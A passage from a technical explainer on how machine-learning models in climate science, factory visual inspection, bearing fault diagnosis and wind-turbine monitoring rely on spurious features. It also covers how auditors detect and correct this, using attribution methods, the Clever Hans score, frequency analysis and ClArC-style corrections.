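| Misses (pixels) | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| Share of labelled pixels found | 7.0% | 14.4% |
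| Share of detections that match a label | 51.9% | 48.7% |

These numbers don't show whether the model improved at its task. The researchers had no labels for overshooting tops, so they used radar-based labels for convection, the rising air that produces storms. Convection covers a much larger area than overshooting tops, so even a perfect detector of the tops would have many misses under these labels. The numbers also don't show the effect of removing the spike. Flattening it could only lower scores, so the additional detections presumably came from the change to the texture function.

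The researchers also used inspection to explain a failure that they couldn't fix by editing the model. On 30 May 2024, the model confused overshooting tops with other cold, bright and textured features of storm clouds. Because the researchers could see all of its functions, they concluded that its strategy was reasonable but its three inputs were not enough. They suggest adding the height of the tropopause, the top of the layer of air where most weather occurs.

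Interpretable models also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is less accurate than more complex approaches, and they had to design its inputs by hand. Limiting the model to brightness, texture and temperature prevents it from relying on a map label or sensor fault that affects none of them, but also from learning signs of overshooting tops that those inputs don't capture. Even a readable function may not have a physical meaning. The one for texture and temperature lowered the score almost everywhere, and the researchers could interpret it only as a correction to the other functions.

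### Obstacles in earth science

Neighbouring grid cells often have nearly the same temperature, so a network can use them interchangeably. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, the formulas *x*₁, *x*₂ and 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ all give the same predictions. Their attributions differ, however, and in the third the second cell would appear to count against the prediction. Bommer and colleagues think such correlations are one reason DeepSHAP did poorly on the convolutional network. Auditors can group neighbouring cells into regions and compare the regions, but distant regions can also be correlated.

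Short records make accidental associations likely. Materia and colleagues estimate that models forecasting the next five to ten years would have no more than a dozen independent samples for training. With 12 samples, two unrelated series have a correlation stronger than 0.58 in about 5% of cases. A researcher who checks 1,000 unrelated candidate series will therefore find about 50 that look promising. Extreme events are rarer still, and repeating the few examples during training doesn't add information.

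Many researchers train neural networks on simulated climates first and then on real observations. This provides more examples, but the network can also learn the simulation's mistakes. Some pool several climate models so that the network learns what they have in common, but this doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share.

Global warming creates associations between almost any two things that have changed over the past century. A network could predict more heatwaves from anything that has risen steadily, such as the number of weather satellites. Removing the trend from the data prevents this but also removes real information, because warming makes heatwaves more likely. Materia and colleagues recommend keeping the trend to improve forecasts and removing it to find natural causes.

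Finally, researchers can test a hospital model at another hospital, but all weather station records come from the same planet and the same century. They can hold out years or regions, but a drop in accuracy is then hard to interpret because the physics may differ too. McGovern and colleagues note that models often do poorly in the opposite hemisphere from the one they were trained on, where many common variables have the opposite sign. A modeller can reverse those signs and test again. If the model still fails, the cause may be a shortcut or a real difference between the hemispheres, such as the amount of land.

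## Images from production lines

Defective parts are rare, so a factory may have thousands of pictures of good bottles but only a few of broken ones, and the next defect may not look like any of them. Many inspection systems therefore use anomaly detection, in which developers train a model only on images of good parts. For each new image, the model calculates an anomaly score, which measures how much the image differs from the good ones. The system rejects the part if the score is above a threshold.

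A model trained only on images of defect-free parts can rely on spurious features, even though no feature can correlate with the label "defective" in its training data. Its score depends on how it measures differences from those images, and differences unrelated to defects can make up most of the score.

Suppose a detector compares photographs of a wooden board and a good board by adding up the squared differences between their pixels. No two boards have the same grain, so each of the 40,000 pixels differs by about 0.05, which adds about 100 to the total. A small hole that changes 25 pixels by 1 adds only 25.

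| Board | Points from the grain | Points from the hole | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| With a hole | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| With a hole, in a smoother image | 64 | 25 | 89 |

A threshold of 112 separates the first two boards, although 80% of the second board's score comes from the grain. The threshold works only as long as the grain contributes about 100 points. If a new camera smooths the images slightly and the grain then changes each pixel by only 0.04, the board with the hole scores 89 and passes inspection. A heatmap might not reveal this dependence on the grain. Each pixel in the hole would be 400 times as bright in the heatmap as a pixel in the grain, so the detector would seem to rely on the hole.

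Artifacts in the data can also mislead anomaly detectors. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector that gave its highest scores to the source tag on horse photographs instead of the horses, because the tag had helped separate the images during training.

### Comparing detection with explanation

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined three types of detector:

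- A kernel density estimator compares an image with all the good training images and gives the most similar ones the most weight.
- An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its score is the squared difference between the image and the reconstruction, on the assumption that it reconstructs defects badly.
- A deep one-class model uses features that a network learned on another task, and measures how far an image's features are from those of good parts.

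The researchers used two collections in which they knew which pixels were anomalous. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of alteration, such as blur or an added dotted line. MVTec AD contains 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and surface, including bottles, zippers and wood. They computed heatmaps with a version of LRP and defined

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

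Detection accuracy is the AUC, here as a percentage. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and a map of the truly anomalous pixels, which is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A high Clever Hans score is meant to identify detectors that find the defects but base their scores on something else. These are some of the highest scores on MVTec AD:

| Detector | Product | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score |
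|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Kernel density estimator | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class model | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

In one photograph of wood, the defects were small holes, but the stripes of the grain dominated the kernel density estimator's heatmap. For a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the edge. For an open zipper, the deep model's heatmap highlighted the border between the fabric and the white background more than the opening.

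The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. The kernel density estimator got 53.7 for zippers, but it detected defective zippers only slightly better than chance, so there was little accuracy for a spurious feature to explain. The cosine similarity also penalises incomplete heatmaps. A heatmap that evenly highlights a quarter of the defect and nothing else has an explanation accuracy of only 50. The heatmaps also explain the whole anomaly score, including any part that good boards share, whereas the AUC depends only on the differences between good and defective boards. Heatmaps of good boards would help to show which part is shared.

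Kauffmann and colleagues trace the misplaced heatmaps to the structure of the detectors. In images with many pixels, the distances to all the training images tend to be similar, so no training image stands out as the nearest. The kernel density estimator's score is then approximately

*o*(*x*) ≈ |*x* − *x̄*|² + constant,

where *x̄* is the average of the good images. The average of many boards is a nearly plain brown surface, so the detector treats any grain as a difference. More photographs of boards would only make the average smoother.

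The other two detectors have different weaknesses. The autoencoder apparently reconstructed the large contamination more easily than the normal details at the bottle's edge. The deep model uses features from a network that learned to ignore some kinds of variation, and a defect may be a variation of that kind.

Because the three detectors have different weaknesses, the researchers also tried averaging their standardised scores. The combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep model but a lower Clever Hans score. They expected it to generalise better but did not test it on images taken under changed conditions.

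### A better resizing method that hides defects

Kauffmann and colleagues ran such a test in their later study, the one that also found that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays by their text. They built a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which adds up the squared pixel differences between an image and its nearest neighbours among the good images. They kept the five MVTec products on which its F1 score was about 0.9 or higher: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. (The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

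The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background. To find out what in the background mattered, the researchers split the score up by frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. The researchers added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back before it reaches the detector. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to the frequencies.

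For example, if an image has two pixels that differ from the good image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. This total can also be split by frequency. The low frequency, which is the change both pixels share, contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and the high frequency, which is the difference between their changes, contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2.

The defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. The background contributed mainly through the high frequencies, which included the printed text on the capsules, the specks on the pills, the stripes in the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrushes.

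This suggested a test. The researchers had shrunk the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some of the original pixels and discards the rest, so noise survives. They now switched to a better method that smooths the image as it shrinks it, as might happen when a factory updates its software. They also tested versions of D2Neighbors that add up plain differences or fourth powers instead of squares, and PatchCore, a widely used detector. PatchCore compares small patches of an image with patches from good parts, using features from a pretrained network. The table gives average F1 scores for the five products, with and without a repair that blurs every image first:

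| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur | Smoother, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Although the images had improved, D2Neighbors with squared differences missed 26% of the defects, up from 4%. As in the example with the boards, less noise lowered every score while the threshold stayed the same. BIFOLD warns that less noise can make a detector treat every part as normal.

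The effect varied between products. For D2Neighbors with squares, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills. PatchCore's largest drop was for toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that smoothing had weakened the thin bent bristles that were the actual defect. If so, part of PatchCore's drop comes from losing valid evidence. They explained only D2Neighbors, so there are no PatchCore heatmaps to check this against.

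The researchers repaired the detectors by applying a Gaussian blur over 11 × 11 pixels to all images in both training and testing. This brought every detector back to at least 0.92. It also shows that the smoother images still contained enough information to find most defects, since the blur removes even more detail. But the researchers tested the repair only on a loss of high frequencies, which the blur was designed to handle. It would not help much if a lamp grew dimmer, because that changes the low frequencies, and on other products it might erase hairline scratches.

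A factory could also set a new threshold after each change. In the example with the boards, a threshold of 76 would work for the smoother images. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the detector, so that nobody has to separately correct each system that uses it. They didn't test a new camera, but one with less noise might have a similar effect.

### Why the detector doesn't learn to ignore noise

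Training a classifier on labelled images encourages it to ignore frequencies that don't help predict the labels. An anomaly detector gets no such feedback. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to inductive biases (preferences built into a model or its training method) than to the data. In D2Neighbors, the bias comes from the distance formula, which gives a difference in the grain the same weight as an equally large difference caused by a defect.

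A higher exponent in the formula gives a few large differences more weight relative to many small ones. For the board with the hole, the hole's share of the score would be about 1% with plain differences, 20% with squares and 99% with fourth powers. The F1 scores after the change in resizing also rise with the exponent. Even with fourth powers, the F1 score fell by 0.08, so the example is simpler than real images.

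Tabulating recorded attributes against the label can reveal a suspicious hospital or camera in a medical collection, but it would not have revealed the reliance on high frequencies. Auditors of an anomaly detector therefore have to examine the distance measure and the features as well as the data.

### What is known from factories

Most published evidence on spurious features in visual inspection comes from benchmarks. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) compares three earlier evaluations of anomaly detectors and finds that two included no real-world product classes, while 10 of the 52 classes in the third were real-world products.

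Studies closer to production tend to focus on questions other than spurious features. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that factory workers at Siemens who saw heatmaps found 13% more defects than colleagues who used a model without explanations. This is a good reason to show inspectors heatmaps, but the experiment did not test whether the model relied on spurious features. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* applies four attribution methods to models that detect defects in castings and metal surfaces, and assesses whether the results agree with expert knowledge. As with the chest X-rays, a heatmap that highlights a sensible region doesn't establish that the model is sound.

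Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, criticise inspection papers for showing heatmaps without checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. They ran this check on networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, keeping wafers from the same production lot in the same data split. They set pixels to zero in order of attribution and measured the model's average confidence along the way, so a lower score means a more accurate heatmap. Grad-CAM scored 0.49 and 0.54 on two convolutional networks, about the same as deleting pixels in random order (0.50 and 0.51). A method for a vision transformer scored 0.22, but this rose to 0.69 when they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Auditors should therefore try more than one way of removing pixels before trusting or rejecting a heatmap.

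### Obstacles in visual inspection

MVTec AD, which *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) calls the standard benchmark, has only 30 defective toothbrushes. If a detector misses 10% of them, the margin of error on that miss rate is about 11 percentage points either way. Factories may also overlook some defective parts when they collect "good" training images, and the detector will then treat those defects as normal.

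Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep pictures of their products and defects private, which may partly explain why so much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. An outside auditor may have to send the factory a test procedure and receive only the resulting numbers.

The original MVTec photographs are unusually uniform. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced their backgrounds with random textures, and the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. Varied backgrounds also make the task harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the detectors had relied on the original ones.

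MVTec has since published a second benchmark, MVTec AD 2, whose test images may have lighting that is absent from the training images. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one detector's score for locating defects was 51.1% lower under mixed lighting. Averaging over all lighting conditions can hide which one lowers the score. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a detector and found that underexposure lowered their AUC by 2.6 and 4.0 points, while overexposure changed little. On glass vials, one lighting change raised the AUC by 6.7 and 12.0 points but lowered the score for locating defects by 8.9 and 13.2. Better detection with worse localisation would be expected if the new lighting gave the detectors a spurious clue, but this result covers only one product.

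RISE, an explanation method that masks random parts of an image, needed 4,000 runs of the model per image in the study by Jia and colleagues. If each run took 5 milliseconds, one explanation would take 20 seconds, far too long for a line that inspects two parts per second. Auditors can still use such methods on a sample of stored images.

When a detector rejects a good part, a worker who checks it will notice the mistake, but a defective part that passes goes to the customer, who may never report it. Suppose 1% of parts are defective and the detector misses 26% of them. Inspectors would need to re-examine about 1,150 accepted parts to have a 95% chance of finding even one defect. It is much easier to send ten known defective parts through the line, which also gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. At the old miss rate of 4%, that chance would still be about a third, so the factory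 should count the misses over several rounds.

Factories can also monitor the scores of ordinary parts, which requires no defective ones. In the board example, the smoother images lower a good board's score from 100 to 64. After a sudden drop like this, the factory should recheck its threshold, even if the detector has stopped raising alarms and production seems unusually good.

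## Vibration and wind-turbine data

A heatmap over a photograph is useful because people can recognise what it highlights, such as a ruler or a source tag. Sensor readings are harder to interpret. A quarter of a second of vibration from a machine may contain 16,000 numbers, and a plot of them looks like noise with a few spikes. If a heatmap highlights the readings at 0.103 and 0.116 seconds, an engineer learns almost nothing, because the same fault will produce spikes at other times in the next recording. *CS-SHAP* (2025), which presents an attribution method for machine faults, notes that attributions over time often capture only when the spikes occurred.

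Auditors can compare a model's attributions with what physics predicts, such as how often a cracked bearing should produce an impact and roughly how much power a turbine should produce in a given wind.

### The fault frequency of a bearing

In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which usually stays still. If the outer ring has a crack, every ball hits it in passing. When the balls press straight outwards, the number of impacts per second is

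*f* = (*n*/2) × *s* × (1 − *d*/*D*),

where *n* is the number of balls, *s* is the number of shaft turns per second, *d* is the diameter of a ball and *D* is the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centres move. For a bearing with 8 balls and *d*/*D* = 0.2, a shaft speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), or 25 turns per second, gives 4 × 25 × 0.8 = 80 impacts per second. At 900 rpm, there are 48.

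An ordinary frequency spectrum may not have a clear peak at 80 Hz, because each impact makes the metal ring briefly at a much higher frequency, say 4,000 Hz. Engineers therefore calculate the envelope, a curve that traces the strength of the vibration over time. With this crack, the envelope rises 80 times per second, so its spectrum has peaks at 80 Hz and at multiples such as 160 and 240 Hz.

### Attributions for frequencies

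Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, a study from Siemens and LMU Munich, found a way to calculate attributions for the envelope spectrum even if a network was trained on raw vibration. It uses the fact that any such signal can be written as

*x*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) cos θ(*t*),

where *A* is the envelope and θ is the phase, which describes the fast ringing inside the envelope. The method works as follows:

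1. Calculate *A* and θ from the recording.
2. Calculate *z*, the spectrum of *A*.
3. Put a step in front of the network that turns *z* back into *A*, multiplies it by cos θ and passes the resulting signal to the network.
4. Treat *z* as the input, keep θ fixed, and apply any attribution method for neural networks.

The network needs no retraining and its output stays the same, as in Kauffmann and colleagues' frequency analysis of production-line images. But each score is now for a frequency that an engineer would check.

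Because θ is fixed, a clue in the ringing itself, such as the resonance of one test rig, gets no separate score. *CS-SHAP* addresses this by using a representation that shows both the ringing frequency and the impact rate.

To measure how well a network agrees with the physics, Decker and colleagues define the informative attribution share (IAS). It is the sum of the absolute attributions at the fault frequency and its multiples, divided by the sum at all frequencies. Suppose a network has these attributions for the bearing above:

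| Envelope frequency | 50 Hz | 80 Hz | 110 Hz | 160 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The scores at 80 and 160 Hz add up to 6, and the absolute values of all five add up to 10, so the IAS is 0.6.

A real spectrum has thousands of frequencies, and many tiny scores can add up to a large total, so the researchers also compare squared attributions, which gives small scores less weight. In the example, the squares sum to 16 + 4 = 20 at the fault frequencies and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 elsewhere. The researchers express the ratio of these sums in decibels, here 10 log₁₀(20/6) = 5.2. A negative value means the sum is larger elsewhere.

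### From artificial to real damage

The researchers used recordings from Paderborn University of 6 undamaged bearings, 6 with artificial damage to the outer ring and 5 with real damage from accelerated wear tests. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (which processes a signal step by step) and a fully connected network to distinguish artificially damaged bearings from undamaged ones at 1,500 rpm. They then tested the networks on real damage, at the same speed and at 900 rpm.

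For comparison, they used a simple physical rule that reports a fault if the fault frequency and its multiples contain more than a certain share of the envelope's energy. In the table, recall is the share of faults found and precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

| Model | Recall, real damage | Precision, real damage | Recall, 900 rpm | Precision, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.994 |
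| LSTM | 0.814 | 0.991 | 0.524 | 0.996 |
| Fully connected | 0.639 | 0.958 | 0.462 | 0.487 |
| Physical rule | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.844 | 0.657 |

All three networks had a recall above 0.99 on the training data, so these scores did not reveal the differences on real damage, but the attributions did. The researchers calculated the attributions with four methods for signals that each network had classified as faulty. For faults that the physical rule could also detect, the convolutional network's attributions agreed best with the physics, followed by those of the LSTM and then the fully connected network, which is the same order as their recall on real damage. In one recording of a real fault, the convolutional network relied mainly on the peak at the fault frequency. The fully connected network missed the fault, and its attributions highlighted several unrelated peaks.

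However, three networks are weak evidence for a general link. There are only six ways to rank them, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The networks also differ in design, which could affect both their attributions and their recall.

At 900 rpm, all three networks found fewer than 60% of the faults, while the physical rule found 84%. Part of this advantage comes from the rule's threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each dataset, including the test sets, to maximise the F1 score. At 900 rpm, the rule raised a false alarm for about 36% of the healthy signals, while the convolutional network raised almost none. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.73. A lower threshold might have let the convolutional network find more faults too.

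Decker and colleagues report no intervention test, but their conversion would make one fairly easy to run. An auditor could erase the envelope's peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples, turn the spectrum back into a signal and check whether the network's output still indicates a fault. As a control, the auditor could erase equally strong peaks elsewhere. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) reports a similar check, in which hiding the features with the highest attributions changed the output more than hiding random ones.

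### Networks that recognise the bearing

Each bearing vibrates in its own way, and in most datasets each bearing has only one label. A network can therefore predict the label by recognising the bearing. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, measured how much this raises test scores when the same bearing is in both the training and test sets.

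The first experiment used simulated data from 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three weak signs of whether the bearing was faulty and a strong mark that identified the bearing. A model that used only the signs of a fault could be at most 90.3% accurate. Logistic regression exceeded this limit on new samples from the bearings it had trained on. On samples from other bearings, it did worse than a small decision tree once there were at least four training bearings, so a developer who tested only on the training bearings would have chosen the wrong model.

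Earlier researchers had found that accuracy on real recordings fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when they held out whole bearings. But this also left fewer bearings to train on, which could itself explain some of the drop. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. They used the Paderborn bearings with real damage and trained separate convolutional networks on the raw signal, its ordinary spectrum and its envelope spectrum. The table gives the AUC, averaged over inner-ring and outer-ring faults:

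| Test recordings | Raw signal | Ordinary spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Same bearings, different operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Same bearings and condition, repeated measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Later part of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network trained on raw signals seemed almost perfect but was hardly better than guessing on new bearings. Even holding out an operating condition, such as a speed or load, gave much higher scores than holding out the bearings. That test also gave the wrong impression of which input works best. The ordinary spectrum scored higher on familiar bearings, but the envelope spectrum was clearly better on new ones, perhaps because it contains less information about the individual bearing.

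The researchers found a similar pattern in the most widely used collection, from Case Western Reserve University. They trained networks on three faulty bearings at one load. With raw signals, the networks had a perfect AUC on the same bearings at other loads but only 0.63 on other bearings. In one network, the internal features with the largest weights had similar values whenever the same bearing was running, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same type of ring damage. Auditors can look for this shortcut by sorting a network's activations by bearing.

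The drop was smaller on a dataset from the University of Ottawa, where the AUC for raw signals fell from 0.90 on bearings seen in training to 0.87 on new ones. That dataset has recordings of each bearing before and after it became faulty, so recognising the bearing is less useful for predicting faults.

Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested models on the same collection. Eight split the data at random, nine held out operating conditions, and one didn't explain its split. All reported scores of at least 94%, and five reported 100%.

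These findings also matter for the experiment by Decker and colleagues. Their networks can't have recognised the bearings with real damage, because the damaged bearings in the training data all had artificial damage. But Decker and colleagues don't report whether they held out any of the six healthy bearings for testing. If they held out none, the high precision of the convolutional network and the LSTM may partly come from recognising healthy bearings from the training data.

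### Comparing a turbine model with physics

Operators of wind turbines use power curve models to predict a turbine's output from the weather and to notice when it produces too little. The physics is well known. The power a turbine takes from the wind is

*P* = ½ρ*Av*³*c*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *A* is the area the blades sweep, *v* is the wind speed and *c* is the share of the wind's power that the turbine captures. In strong wind, the turbine turns its blades to reduce *c* and protect the generator.

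Letzgus and Müller compared learned power curves with a simple physical model that corrects the manufacturer's power curve for air density and turbulence (how much the wind speed varies within ten minutes). They calculated Shapley values for both kinds of model and checked whether wind speed, density and turbulence contributed similarly.

The attributions use the lowest measured value of each input as their baseline, so they start from roughly zero power. A plot of them against wind speed therefore resembles an ordinary power curve, which engineers know how to read.

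This baseline is less suitable for explaining why a turbine produces too little. *XpertAI* (2024) points out that underperformance is always relative to some operating state. Suppose a turbine would produce 1,000 kW in today's wind but produces only 900 kW because it doesn't face the wind directly. If the baseline has no wind, adding the misalignment before the wind doesn't change the output, while adding it after the wind lowers the output by 100 kW. Its Shapley value is the average, a loss of 50 kW. If the baseline has today's wind and no misalignment, the Shapley value is a loss of the full 100 kW.

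Letzgus and Müller tested this by adding artificial misalignments of up to 15 degrees to real data. Baselines that used the lowest or average inputs misestimated the power loss. A baseline with no misalignment and typical conditions for the current wind speed was much more accurate. With this baseline, they found that one reading about 100 kW below the learned curve was due to the weather. Another reading was 40 kW above the curve even though the turbine was misaligned, because favourable weather had offset the loss.

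### What agreement with the physics predicted

To calculate an agreement score, Letzgus and Müller correlate the attributions of the learned and the physical model separately for each input, then combine the results:

agreement = 0.8 × wind speed + 0.15 × air density + 0.05 × turbulence

The weights reflect how much each input matters for the output. The data came from four 2-megawatt turbines at one site. They covered two years in ten-minute averages, with one year for training and the other for testing. These are the results for one turbine, where the physical model had an average error (root mean square) of 53.5 kW:

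| Model | Test error (kW) | Wind speed | Air density | Turbulence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 37.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 36.7 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Small neural network | 35.7 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Large neural network | 34.5 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Because wind speed has a large weight, even a model that handles density and turbulence badly scores near 0.9. The large network had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement of these four models. Letzgus (2022) found the same pattern in an earlier study of two turbines, *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models*. He compared it to the Clever Hans effect but left open whether the consequences are as serious.

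Networks with similar test errors could also work differently. Letzgus and Müller trained the small network ten times on the same data from this turbine, changing only the random starting weights. The test error had a standard deviation of only 0.5 kW, but the average of the three correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.87.

To test the models under changed conditions, the researchers trained them on shorter periods, from two weeks upwards, and tested them on the whole second year. A model trained only on winter weeks, for example, would also be tested on summer output. They kept only models that had beaten the physical model on validation data from the training period. For models trained on up to three months of data, validation error correlated only weakly with test error (0.26). The agreement score had a stronger correlation with test error (−0.63), so models that agreed more with the physics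 tended to make smaller errors.

This correlation is better evidence than the ranking of three bearing networks because it comes from many models. But the models all come from one site, and their training periods differed in length. More data tends to improve both agreement and accuracy, so some of the correlation may reflect how much data each model had. Comparing models whose training data cover equally long periods would show how much of the correlation remains.

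Letzgus and Müller stress that full agreement is not the aim, because a learned model gets a lower agreement score even when it corrects a weakness of the physical model. The turbine in the table is the one where the physical model's error was largest, and where the learned models improved on it most and agreed with it least. They therefore treat low agreement as a reason to reject a model, and let an expert decide what counts as too low.

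### Obstacles in machine monitoring

Many sensors on a machine measure related quantities, which causes the same problem as neighbouring grid cells in climate data. For example, air density depends on temperature, so Shapley values may divide the credit between the two in a way that has little to do with the cause. This affects many studies, because SHAP was by far the most common explanation method in the 102 papers reviewed in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024).

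Even an accurate attribution may not identify the broken part. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) gives the example of a machine tool that overheats. An explanation of the alarm would highlight the temperature, but the cause might be a faulty thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle. Engineers can look for the cause by changing one machine setting at a time and measuring the effect.

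Operating conditions can also coincide with faults. If workers slow a machine down when it starts to sound wrong, most recordings of faults will be from low speeds, and a network can learn to recognise the speed rather than the fault. Auditors should therefore record healthy and faulty bearings at the same speeds. A bearing's fault frequency changes with shaft speed, so if a network relies on a peak that stays at 50 Hz at every speed, the peak probably comes from the electricity supply.

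Holding out whole bearings doesn't solve this problem. Vieira and colleagues point out that if all the fault recordings contain interference that the healthy ones lack, a network can still use it on new bearings. Also, factories often record which sensor produced a signal but not which bearing was installed. The researchers suggest holding out sensors instead. They prefer holding out groups of neighbouring sensors or whole machines, because a sensor can pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings.

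The hardest cases are faults that the physical rule can't detect. In the study by Decker and colleagues, all three networks classified these signals correctly but had a low IAS. The networks may have used a valid sign of the fault that engineers don't know about, or a shortcut. Attributions to the envelope are also less useful when the signal has no regular impacts. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) reports that two of the methods it tested did poorly on healthy bearings and on bearings with a damaged ball for this reason. To find out what the network uses, engineers can install several new healthy and faulty bearings in the same machine, one after another, and run them all at the same speed and load. If the network can no longer tell the healthy bearings from the faulty ones, it was probably relying on something other than the fault.

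## Correcting the model and testing it again

Once a test has shown that a model relies on a spurious feature, its developers can correct the training data, the network or both. The table lists the main corrections, roughly in order of increasing time and computation. The order can change, for instance if the original training run took weeks. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network.

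| Correction | What people have to supply | Computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a concept direction (P-ClArC) | Labels for some images, saying whether the feature is present | Seconds, plus optional fine-tuning |
| Retrain the last layer (Deep Feature Reweighting, DFR) | A small set with equal numbers from every group | A short fine-tuning run |
| Crop or mask the images | A region that contains no valid evidence | A new training run |
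| Delete or reweight images | Feature labels for all training images | A new training run |
| Penalise a concept direction (RR-ClArC) | The same labels as for P-ClArC | Longer fine-tuning |
| Penalise attributions (Right for the Right Reasons, RRR) | A mask for each affected image | Longer fine-tuning |
| Train on counterfactuals (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, CFKD) | An expert's verdict on each generated image | Training a generator, then fine-tuning |
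| Collect new data | New cases in which the feature and the label disagree | A new training run |

### Changing the data

Deleting the affected images is simple but wasteful. In the pen-mark example with 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy images, deleting every image with ink leaves 100 diseased and 900 healthy ones. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the deleted images also contain valid features the model could have learned from.

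Developers can instead keep all 2,000 images and weight the 200 that show ink without disease, or disease without ink, nine times as heavily as the rest. Ink then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, but a large network may memorise those 200 images. Group DRO adjusts such weights during training, raising them for whichever group has had the highest loss. It also needs strong regularisation to limit memorising.

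Cropping works only if the spurious feature lies outside the region that matters. In the study by Harkness and colleagues, cropping removed annotations at the edge of the chest X-rays but not the wires across the lungs.

### Penalising or removing the feature inside the network

RRR adds a penalty to the training loss when the output is sensitive to pixels in the spurious region:

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ ∂log *f*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

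Here *f* is the predicted probability, the mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for pixels on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the mask covers two pixels with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, the sum of their squares is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Gradients on the lesion add nothing to the penalty. A person can draw the masks, or software can derive them from heatmaps of a concept direction, but no mask can isolate a tint.

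The ClArC methods (short for Class Artifact Compensation) work on internal activations, so they can also handle a tint. They start from a concept direction *h*, which auditors estimate from images with and without the feature, here scaled to length 1. P-ClArC replaces an image's activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*s* − *s̄*)*h*,

where *s* = *h*ᵀ*a* is the image's score for the feature and *s̄* is the average score of images without it. Every image then has the same score, so the later layers can't use it to tell images apart.

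Suppose one unit responds to rulers and another to irregular lesion borders, and the estimated direction is *h* = (0.8, 0.6). An image with a ruler has activations (5, 5), so *s* is 7. If *s̄* is 2, P-ClArC subtracts (7 − 2)*h* = (4, 3) and leaves (1, 2). The ruler activation falls from 5 to 1, but the border activation also falls, from 5 to 2, because the estimated direction includes the border unit as well as the ruler unit.

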